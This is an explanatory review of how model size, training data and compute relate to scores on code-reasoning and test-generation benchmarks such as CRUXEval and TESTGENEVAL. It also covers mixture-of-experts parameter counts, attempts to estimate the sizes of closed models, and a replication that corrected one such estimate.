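# Model scale and performance on code-reasoning and test-generation benchmarks

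## The question, the quantities and the two kinds of benchmark

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large collection of text and code, to continue a text one small piece at a time. Developers and researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatically marked answers. Code-reasoning benchmarks measure whether a model can work out what a program does without running it. Test-generation benchmarks measure whether a model can write tests, which are short programs that check other programs for faults.

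The usual explanation for rising scores is scale, meaning bigger models, more training data and more computing power. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) supports this explanation. It showed that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as all three grow, and that details such as the model's depth or width matter far less. When one developer builds several models with the same design, the largest usually scores highest.

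Scores follow model size much less closely in rankings that mix developers and years. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that smaller models with carefully chosen data or a different design sometimes outperform larger models trained on more text. Size can still improve scores within a model family. Suppose an older model with 7 billion parameters scores 30, a 70-billion model from the same family scores 50, and a newer 7-billion model scores 55. Size helped within the older family, but the newer 7-billion model ranks first.

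### Three claims about scale

"Scale explains the gain" can mean that parameter count predicts the ranking, that training compute predicts the score, or that raising scale caused the gain. People switch between these claims without noticing, even though evidence for one often doesn't support another.

If parameter count predicts the ranking, the larger of any two models on a list should usually score higher. Checking this requires models of known size, scores from the same test conditions, and a count of the pairs in which the larger model scores higher. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that companies routinely keep the parameter counts of proprietary models secret, which limits the models that can be compared. The result also depends on which models are on the list. In the invented example, the larger of the two older models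 scores higher, but the older 70-billion-parameter model scores lower than the newer small one.

If training compute predicts the score, a curve fitted to some models should also give roughly the right score for other models. Predicting the scores of later releases is the hardest test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using six benchmarks, none of them about coding. They plotted the scores of thousands of models against the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage of training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile, which is close to the best score that models reach at each level of compute, using earlier models, and checked it on later ones. The curve predicts what is attainable, and any particular model may score well below it. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly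 that they do not claim compute is the only driver.

Liu and colleagues first predict the scores of 92 open models from parameter count and training data volume alone. They then add other facts, such as the share of code in the training data. If this reduces the prediction errors, the added facts contain information about the scores that scale alone does not.

The claim that raising scale caused the gain is about what would have happened otherwise. König and colleagues define the effect of a change to a training recipe, meaning all the choices that go into building a model, as

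τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe, a is the change (say, doubling the parameters), y(a) is the score with the change, y(∅) is the score without it, and E is the average over the random variation between training runs. The ideal experiment is to train the same recipe at both sizes, several times each, and compare the average scores. This is too expensive for the largest models. Researchers can instead run the experiment on small models, which identifies a cause, though it may work differently at larger sizes. Or they can compare models that other people have already released.

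Comparing released models takes few resources, but it introduces confounders, factors that influence both the supposed cause and the result. Release date is an important one. König and colleagues explain that newer model families reach a given score with much less compute. Better designs could account for this, but so could changes in training data over the same years, and there is evidence that developers increasingly choose data that resembles benchmark tasks. A comparison by date alone cannot separate the effects of design and data.

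*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) offers a law that predicts benchmark accuracy from training compute, and presents rising capabilities as "a direct and measurable consequence of scale". This causal claim holds only to the extent that the training runs used to fit the law differ only in scale.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Scale covers a model's parameter count (N), the number of tokens it processes in training (D) and its training compute (C). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. N is the usual measure of a model's size, and "7B" in a model's name stands for 7 billion parameters. Software splits text into tokens, typically short words or parts of words, before a model processes it. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

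For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, a simple formula connects them:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues explain the 6. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, and *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) replaces N with the number of these active parameters.

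Two models from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, show what the formula does. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs

Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but by design the two took nearly the same compute to train. Gopher should therefore score well above Chinchilla if scores follow parameter count, and about the same if they follow compute.

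The formula is an approximation that leaves out, among other things, the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares it with a fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 models, and the fuller count is 12% higher for the 7B model and 20% higher for the 70B model. Errors of that size hardly matter when the models in a comparison differ a thousandfold in compute, but they do matter when judging whether two models are equal in compute.

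Even exact figures for compute would not settle how good a model is. Hoffmann and colleagues model the training loss, the error in predicting the next token, as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as parameters increase, and the third shrinks as tokens increase. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Because parameters and tokens have separate terms, two models trained with the same compute can have different losses.

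This also makes "raising scale" ambiguous. Adding parameters raises compute if the number of training tokens is fixed, but requires training on fewer tokens if compute is fixed. These are different experiments, so anyone making a causal claim about size has to specify which one they mean. Loss is also different from a benchmark score, and a law that predicts how well a model continues text may be of little use for predicting whether it can trace a loop.

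### Training stages, families and harnesses

Compute figures usually describe pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large and varied collection of text. Post-training follows, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, describe its standard sequence as supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from worked examples, and then reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and is rewarded for correct results. They budget reinforcement learning compute separately from pretraining compute.

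Many developers now add mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes one. Under that definition, mid-training uses more specialized data than pretraining, such as code or mathematics, mixed with general text, and typically runs longer than fine-tuning but shorter than pretraining. *OctoThinker* (2025) gives a similar account and reports that the name may have first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Mid-training data for code can include records of running programs.

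These later stages complicate any claim about compute. Zhang and colleagues assign each model the pretraining compute of its base model, the version before post-training. If ten teams post-train the same base model differently, all ten resulting models have the same compute value, so pretraining compute cannot explain the differences in their scores.

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size, such as Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A generation is a release stage within a family, so Llama 3.1 is a later generation than Llama 2. A new generation usually brings new data and training methods. Comparing sizes within one generation therefore comes closest to the ideal experiment, although the developer may have treated the sizes differently.

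A benchmark score depends partly on things outside the model. Many systems run a model in a loop in which it reasons, calls a tool such as a code runner, and reads the result. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) defines the harness as everything around that loop, including the tools, memory handling, and the rules for retrying and stopping. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, and notes that some researchers prefer the word "scaffold". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the model and harness jointly produce a benchmark score, though published scores generally name only the model.

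### Code reasoning: the design of CRUXEval

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, built a code-reasoning benchmark from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Each function comes with one input and the output it produces, and each pair yields two questions. In output prediction, the model sees the function and the input and has to state the output. In input prediction, it sees the function and the output and has to find an input that would produce it. The following toy function, which is not from the benchmark, is about the right size:

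```python
def f(items):
    out = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out[::-1]
```

The function drops repeated items and reverses what is left. The output question is:

```python
assert f([3, 1, 3, 2]) == ??
```

Going through the loop, the list `out` becomes `[3]`, then `[3, 1]`, stays the same at the second 3, and becomes `[3, 1, 2]`. The last line reverses it, so the answer is `[2, 1, 3]`. A model that overlooks the reversal will answer `[3, 1, 2]`, and one that misses the check for repeats will include 3 twice. The input question is:

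```python
assert f(??) == [2, 1, 3]
```

Several answers are correct here, including `[3, 1, 2]` and `[3, 1, 3, 2]`. The benchmark accepts any of them because it checks an answer by inserting it into the assertion and running the code. Output prediction tests whether a model can follow execution step by step. Gu and colleagues think input prediction takes a higher-level understanding of what the function is for.

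Gu and colleagues generated the functions with Code Llama 34B, a coding model from Meta. They gave it the names of 69 standard Python operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, and asked for functions that use them, along with test inputs. They collected about 102,000 functions, then removed any with heavy arithmetic, random behavior, outside libraries or long running times. They wanted to keep problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without needing extra memory, so that a wrong answer would point to a failure to follow the code rather than a failure at arithmetic.

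They chose 800 problems partly with model size in mind. They used repeated random samples to check how many problems were needed for Code Llama 34B to score reliably higher than Code Llama 13B, and 800 was enough. They also estimated that the choice of problems alone adds noise of about 1.5 percentage points to a model's score. The noise is usually smaller when two models are compared on the same problems, because the same ones tend to be hard for both, but a one-point gap is still weak evidence that one model is better.

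Models can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so researchers need a rule for scoring them. The common one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging this quantity over all problems:

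pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is the average share of single attempts that succeed. A model that gets 2 of 10 attempts right on a problem has a pass@1 of 20% but a pass@5 of about 78% on that problem, so comparing one model's pass@1 with another's pass@5 would be meaningless.

### Test generation: coverage and mutation score

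In a test-generation benchmark the model receives code and writes tests for it. Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *TESTGENEVAL*, for example, give a model a whole file from a real Python project and ask for a matching test file. Marking the result is harder than marking a predicted output, because a test can run without error and still be useless. A one-line function is enough to show why:

```python
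def is_adult(x):
    return x >= 18
```

A test might check that `is_adult(30)` returns `True`. This test passes and runs every line of the function. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, so line coverage here is 100%. Some studies count branches instead, meaning the different paths a program can take at each decision.

Suppose a programmer accidentally changes `>=` to `>`. The function is now wrong for people who are exactly 18, but `is_adult(30)` still returns `True`, so the test still passes. A test that checks `is_adult(18)` catches the fault, because the correct function returns `True` and the faulty one returns `False`.

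Mutation testing turns this into a measurement. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The faulty copies are called mutants, and a test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, define the mutation score as

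mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants

Take three mutants of `is_adult`: one returns `x > 18`, one returns `x < 18`, and one always returns `True`. The score climbs as the tests improve, while coverage has nowhere to go:

| Values of x in the tests | Line coverage | Mutants that survive | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | `x > 18`, always `True` | 1/3 |
| 30, 18 | 100% | always `True` | 2/3 |
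| 30, 18, 17 | 100% | none | 3/3 |

Wang and colleagues describe the same kind of miss in a function that checks dates. One mutant rejects the first day of the month. A language model's tests tended to use day 0, which is invalid, or days well inside the month, and often left out day 1. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, make the general point that a new test can send different data down the same path and so catch a fault without adding coverage.

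Coverage is also easy to game. Jain and colleagues note that a test file could call every function and check none of the results. It would pass and could reach full coverage, but it would miss all three mutants of `is_adult`.

Mutation scores take a lot of compute to calculate, since the tests must be run again for every mutant. A perfect score may be impossible, because some mutants behave exactly like the original code and no test can kill them. For example, if x is always a whole number, `x > 17` and `x >= 18` are the same condition. The method also assumes that the original code is correct. If the legal age were really 21, a test that expects `True` for 18 would still earn credit for killing mutants, even though the expected result is wrong.

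The two kinds of benchmark overlap. To write the check for `is_adult(18)`, a model has to know what the function returns for 18, which is an output-prediction question. Jain and colleagues describe the skill that CRUXEval measures as one part of test generation. The model also has to choose 18 as an input worth testing, and output-prediction benchmarks don't test that choice because they supply the input.

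## Which number counts as a model's size

Using the formula C ≈ 6ND, or checking whether larger models score higher, requires a parameter count, N. This number is hard to determine for most of the strongest current models, because many open models have two parameter counts that differ by a factor of ten or more, and most closed models have no published count.

*GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (Z.ai, 2026) lists the size of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as "744B-A40B", which means 744 billion total parameters and 40 billion active ones. The two counts differ because the model uses a mixture-of-experts design.

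### How a mixture-of-experts layer handles a token

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list. A typical layer first brings in information from other tokens, a step known as attention, and then passes each token separately through a block of parameters called a feed-forward network. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many of these networks side by side, the experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. In a common version, this takes four steps:

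1. The router computes a score for every expert, sᵢ = wᵢ · x. Here x is the token's list of numbers and wᵢ is a list of parameters that the router learned for expert i.
2. The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The others do no work on this token.
3. The router converts the remaining scores into weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. Each chosen expert processes x, and the layer adds up the weighted results: y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

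Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 2. For some token, the router's scores are 2.0, 0.5, 1.3 and −1.0, so it keeps the first and third experts. A standard conversion (raising e to each of the two kept scores and dividing by the sum of the results) gives them weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. The layer's output is then 0.67 times the first expert's result plus 0.33 times the third's. The next token may go to the second and fourth experts, and the next layer has its own router and experts.

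A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active. For example, a hypothetical model might have 4 billion parameters that every token uses, such as those for attention, and 64 experts per layer, with each expert accounting for 1 billion parameters across all layers. The model would have 4 + 64 = 68 billion parameters in total. If each token uses 4 experts per layer, only 4 + 4 = 8 billion are active for any one token. In GLM-5.2, about 5% of the parameters are active at a time.

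### What each count predicts

Active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic a model does. At two operations per active parameter, GLM-5.2 needs about 80 billion operations per token, while a dense model with the same total of 744 billion parameters would need about 1.5 trillion. Memory use depends on the total count, because the next token may need any of the experts. In the 16-bit version that Z.ai offers, each parameter takes two bytes, so the parameters alone fill about 1.5 terabytes. The 8-bit version needs about half as much.

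Long inputs require extra computation that neither the total nor the active parameter count reflects. GLM-5.2 has the same total and active counts as its predecessor, GLM-5.1, but Z.ai reports that a change to its attention design cut the arithmetic per token by a factor of 2.9 when the input is a million tokens long. GLM-5.2 also scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical tasks in a computer terminal, with 81.0 compared to 62.0 for GLM-5.1.

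The choice of count also affects how much a model family seems to have grown. Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Z.ai more than doubled total parameters, from 355 to 744 billion, but increased active parameters by a quarter, from 32 to 40 billion. Training tokens rose from 23 to 28.5 trillion. With active parameters, the compute formula gives roughly 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for GLM-4.5 and 6.8 × 10²⁴ for GLM-5, an increase of about 55%. Using GLM-5's total count instead would overestimate its training compute by a factor of almost 19.

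It is less clear whether the total or active parameter count should better predict skill. Any expert can store a fact, so recall should depend on the total count. Tracing a program takes calculation on each token, so there is reason to expect the active count to matter more for that task. The direct evidence so far is about recall.

Some of it comes from Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*. Nikolić took 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, gave models short fragments of them, and recorded how often each model produced the correct next word. Larger models had memorized more. For 19 dense models, a curve relating this accuracy to size had an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.) Applied to a mixture-of-experts model, the curve gives the size of a dense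 model that memorizes about as well:

| Model | Active parameters | Dense model with similar memorization | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 40B | 444B | 744B |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 17B | 156B | 397B |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 47B | 89B | 300B |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 3B | 51B | 80B |

All four models memorize like dense models much larger than their active parameter counts but smaller than their total counts. The ratio of estimated to total size varies a lot, and Nikolić warns that the curve cannot give precise sizes for mixture-of-experts models. The curve puts WizardLM-2 8x22B at 302 billion parameters, well above its true total of 176 billion.

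### Models with undisclosed sizes

Nikolić points out that without a published parameter count, nobody can tell whether a closed model scores higher because of better algorithms, better data or more parameters.

The price of a token depends on more than a model's size, though people often use it to estimate size because larger models cost more to run. It also depends on the number of active parameters, the number of bits per parameter, how many requests the company processes together and how much profit it wants. The 2.9-fold saving in GLM-5.2, for example, could lower its price on long inputs without any change in size.

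Nikolić's estimates suggest that product tiers are also an unreliable guide to size across generations. Within one generation, a "mini" model is probably smaller than the full version, and the estimates follow that order. But Nikolić's curve puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 144 billion parameters and Gemini 3 Flash at 638 billion. It puts Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from a lower tier, at 207 billion, above Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are rough because Nikolić fitted the curve to dense models, and it is much less precise for mixture-of-experts models.

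Response times may also help in estimating a model's size. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, first estimate a model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it. They then use the width and the time the model takes to produce its first token to estimate the number of layers and parameters. In tests on 32 open models, their estimates were within 53% of the true parameter count for models above 3 billion parameters, so a 100-billion-parameter model could be estimated at anywhere from 47 to 153 billion.

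For closed models, Nikolić gives only lower bounds. He calculates two figures and reports the higher one. The first is half the fitted curve's estimate, because when he left out each dense model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. The second is the size of the largest dense model that the closed model reliably beats at memorization. The bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he checked, but they were often loose. The lower bound was 222 billion parameters for GLM-5 and 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion. Among closed models, it was 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4, but these bounds don't establish which of the two is larger.

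### Estimating size from obscure facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, tried to estimate model sizes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). The study drew wide attention for putting GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) then replicated it on the forum LessWrong in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. Li has since revised the paper, and the figures below come from the current version unless otherwise noted.

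A model can work out some answers, such as the sum of two numbers it has never seen together, but it must have stored others, such as the year a small museum opened. If each parameter holds at most b bits of information, storing F bits of facts takes at least F/b parameters, however the model is trained.

Li assembled 1,400 questions. GPT-5 generated 401, 557 came from the public database Wikidata, 345 asked about the work of particular computer scientists, and Li added 97 by hand or from earlier versions. The questions range in difficulty from the capital of Norway to the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Li sorted them into seven tiers of 200 using six landmark models of increasing capability, from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly, and the last tier holds the questions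 that none could answer.

A model's score A is its share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

N is the total parameter count in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and the fit has an R² of 0.91. Solving for N turns a score into a size:

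N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. The exponent is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67, and 10^3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4,700 billion (4.7 trillion) parameters. Because the score is in the exponent, one more percentage point would raise the estimate by about 16%. Li's 90% range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The method does fairly well on open models. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. GPT-5.5's size is harder to estimate because very few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so the fitted line has to extend past nearly all of its data.

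Refusals also distort the results, because a model that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that can't answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and the older model refused 15%, so refusals may explain much of the gap.

A higher product tier may not mean a larger model. On these questions, GPT-5 Pro scored only 1.2 points above GPT-5. When both got a rare fact wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which models from different companies almost never do. This suggests that the two share the same parameters and that "Pro" mostly uses more computing time per answer.

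### The replication

Sturb and LawrenceC found two problems with the original version, the first in its scoring. Li originally deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a tier's score could be negative. Suppose a small model answers 20 of 200 hard questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines the rest. Its score is (20 − 100) / 200 = −0.4. The paper stated that such scores stayed negative, but Li's code raised them to zero.

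This mattered because small models guess wrongly more often. Removing the floor lowered the average score of models below 1 billion parameters from around 0.05 to around −0.39, but that of models above 500 billion only from 0.57 to 0.51. The floor had made the line much too flat. An extra 0.1 of score corresponded to a model almost five times as large on the flat line and a little over twice as large on the corrected one, and these factors compound for models at the top of the scale.

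The second problem was the questions themselves, 131 of which Sturb and LawrenceC flagged as ambiguous or wrong. Most of these were about researchers who share a name with another researcher. In a question about which country contains Cape Simpson, the only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Removing the flagged questions and the floor lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

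| | Original version | Sturb and LawrenceC | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction for a wrong answer | 1 point | 1 point | none |
| Negative tier scores | raised to zero | kept | cannot occur |
| Questions used | 1,400 | 1,269 | 1,311 |
| GPT-5.5 estimate | 9.7T | 1.5T | 4.7T |
| 90% range | 3.2T–29T | 0.3T–8.3T | 1.5T–15.1T |

Sturb and LawrenceC take the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices, and they don't present 1.5 trillion as the true size. Li agreed in a reply under the post, explaining that he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. He listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under different scoring rules and sets of open models, and concluded that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The current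 version reports ranges and removes the deduction, which makes the floor irrelevant.

### What survived

Recall rose steadily with size among open models, and total parameters predicted recall better than active ones. Both findings held up under every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters had an R² of 0.79 and active parameters 0.51 in the original version. In the current version, which has 41 such models, the values are 0.67 and 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC think these numbers exaggerate the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters and such a narrow range lowers R² almost automatically. The active count was only about 13% worse when measured by the typical error in predicting a model's size.

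The third surviving result concerns time. Li added the release date to the regression:

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

If newer models recalled more facts than older ones of the same size, β₂ would be positive. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it was 0.13 percentage points per month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). In the original version, with 96 models, it was −0.10, and neither estimate differs reliably from zero. Under the densing law, models need fewer and fewer parameters to reach a given score, which would imply a β₂ of about 1.3 points per month. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the test with adjustments for developer and model family, and the coefficient stayed close to zero. They add that this does not refute the densing law in general, because its proponents did not intend it to cover factual recall.

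On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, a reasoning test made up of difficult science questions, Li found that open models of a given size gained about 2 points per month. Across the same 30 models, size alone predicted GPQA scores less well (R² = 0.52) than scores on obscure facts (R² = 0.90). Li did not test code reasoning, but an output-prediction question supplies the whole function and its input, so it requires very little obscure knowledge and is probably closer to GPQA. If so, even an exact size estimate based on recall would be a poor guide to how well a closed model traces code.

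## What more parameters do when the training recipe stays the same

The best evidence that scale helps comes from comparing models that differ almost only in size. More parameters usually improve results on code, but the gain varies widely with the amount of training data and the difficulty of the task.

### Scaling laws for code

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their loss formula to models trained mostly on ordinary text. The formula has a floor, a term for parameters (N) and a term for training tokens (D). In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also works for code. They trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters from scratch on 2 to 128 billion tokens of public GitHub code. All the models shared the same basic design, and the smaller training sets were subsets of the larger ones. They then measured each model's loss on 6.3 million tokens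 of private company code, which they had checked for overlap with the training data. This is close to the ideal experiment for a causal claim about scale, except that each setting had only one run.

Loss fell steadily as either N or D increased. The fitted formula is

L(N, D) = 0.219 + 534/N^0.485 + 76.1/D^0.298

Doubling the parameters multiplies the second term by 2^−0.485, or about 0.71, a 29% reduction. Doubling the tokens reduces the third term by only 19%, so it takes a lot of data to bring that term down.

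The formula also shows how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. Since compute is roughly 6ND, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the loss by 0.485% of the parameter term, and the reduction in tokens raises it by 0.298% of the token term. The split is best when these two changes cancel out.

Luo and colleagues tested this with three more models, each trained with about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. All three lie outside the range of the original 117 in either parameters or tokens. The table shows the two terms of the formula, the loss it predicts and the loss they measured:

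| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Token term | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37B | 127B | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.266 | 0.257 |
| 150 | 2.27B | 341B | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.254 |
| 424 | 1.34B | 567B | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.263 | 0.259 |

Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that many developers treat as the standard for ordinary text. At that ratio, the token term for code is four times the parameter term, so moving compute from parameters to data lowers the loss. The model with 150 tokens per parameter had the lowest loss, although it was only about a third the size of the largest model. Luo and colleagues therefore call code "data-hungry". They suggest that code is repetitive, so a model learns the common patterns early and then needs many more tokens to see anything new.

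The formula predicted a slightly lower loss for the 1.34-billion-parameter model than for the 6.37-billion one, but the smaller model's measured loss was higher. So at very high data ratios, a shortage of parameters may hurt more than the formula implies.

Luo and colleagues got better predictions from a more flexible formula, the Farseer law. It has the form

L(N, D) = u(N) + v(N)/D^w(N)

where u, v and w all change with model size, so the benefit of extra data can differ between small and large models. Its error for the 150-token model was about 0.1%, compared with 3.4% for the simpler formula. The two also disagree about the limit. In the simpler formula, loss can never fall below 0.219, while in the Farseer fit the floor approaches zero as models grow. Runs with at most a few billion parameters cannot settle which is right, and neither fit is good evidence of a ceiling, or of the lack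 of one, for much larger models.

Luo and colleagues saw no sign that the effect of model size was weakening within the range they studied. They found that extra parameters lower the loss more for code than for ordinary text. Specialized code models tend to be small, which Luo and colleagues attribute mainly to a shortage of good training code and the need for fast responses.

They also repeated the set of runs twice with ordinary text mixed into the code. According to the fitted curves, making 30% of the data ordinary text helps a model with 32 million parameters until it has been trained on about 300 code tokens per parameter. At 940 million parameters, pure code is better at every ratio of code tokens to parameters. The smallest models they trained had 200 million parameters, so the result for 32 million is an extrapolation. If it is right, choosing data based on an experiment with a very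 small model could lead to the wrong choice for a larger one.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted the formula separately to seven programming languages. For each language they trained models of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, on six amounts of data, for 420 models in total. Python had the largest exponents, so its loss fell fastest as parameters and data increased. Rust's were notably smaller. They explain that Rust's strict syntax and explicit types make it easier to learn with a small model and little data. CRUXEval and TESTGENEVAL both use Python, so they may show a larger benefit from scale than the same tasks in Rust would.

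Yang and colleagues also concluded that more data helps more than more parameters in every language. At the scale they typically used, the formula from Luo and colleagues is consistent with this. Its exponent is larger for parameters, but the benefit of a doubling also depends on how large each term is to begin with. For a typical run by Yang and colleagues, with 1.3 billion parameters and 32 billion tokens, the formula gives a parameter term of 0.020 and a token term of 0.056. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.006, and doubling the tokens by about 0.010.

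### Why a lower loss need not raise scores in proportion

Loss is an average over all tokens, including many easy ones such as closing brackets, while a benchmark answer earns credit only if it is entirely correct. Suppose a question takes ten steps to trace, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right. Raising that chance from 50% to 60% raises the model's score on such questions only from 0.1% to 0.6%, but raising it from 90% to 95% raises the score from 35% to 60%.

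Researchers who have tried to measure the relationship directly usually use bits per character instead of loss per token, because losses per token aren't comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Bits per character is the loss per token, in bits, multiplied by the average number of tokens per character. It also measures how well the model could compress the text, and lower is better.

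*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reported that benchmark scores, including those on coding tasks, rise linearly as compression improves. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer code models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on a wider set of tasks, including CRUXEval, and measured compression on code the models had not seen. They found that the linear relationship did not hold for these models, and that the logarithm of the combined score followed a roughly straight line instead, with a correlation of −0.956.

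On such a line, equal improvements in compression multiply the score by equal factors. If one improvement takes a model from 20 to 30, the next one of the same size takes it from 30 to 45. This can't continue indefinitely because the maximum score is 100. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier study's results looked like a straight line because they covered only a short stretch of the curve.

Each doubling of parameters lowers the loss by less than the one before, but a given reduction in loss can add more points when the score is already higher. The gain in points per doubling could therefore rise for a while before it falls. The curve from Xuyang and colleagues does not isolate the effect of size, however, because the models also differ in data and design.

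Formatting may be another reason small models score low. Models that have only been through pretraining often answer in the wrong format, so the marking program finds no code to test. The researchers therefore briefly trained the models on about 5,000 correctly formatted examples, chosen to add as little new knowledge as possible. On one benchmark, this reduced the number of empty answers from 136 to 1 for StarCoder2-3B and from 13 to 4 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Without this training, part of the gap between the two models would have reflected formatting rather than coding skill.

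### Code-reasoning scores by size

CRUXEval (Gu et al., 2024) found a fairly clear benefit from size on both input and output prediction, for example between Code Llama 13B and 34B. But size did not explain every difference, since DeepSeek Coder 33B beat Code Llama 34B on output prediction with almost the same number of parameters. Weaker models also solved some problems that stronger ones got wrong every time.

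Those models are now old, and newer ones have nearly reached the top of the scale on output prediction. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, compared two pairs of models that write out their reasoning before answering. They ran each model ten times on every question:

| Model | Output prediction | Input prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 25.2% |
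| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3% | 30.2% |

The larger model scored higher in both pairs. Its lead on output prediction was only 3.8 points in one pair and 1.8 in the other, but the smaller models' scores left little room for improvement. Qwen3-32B made about a third fewer errors than Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-120B made about 40% fewer than GPT-OSS-20B.

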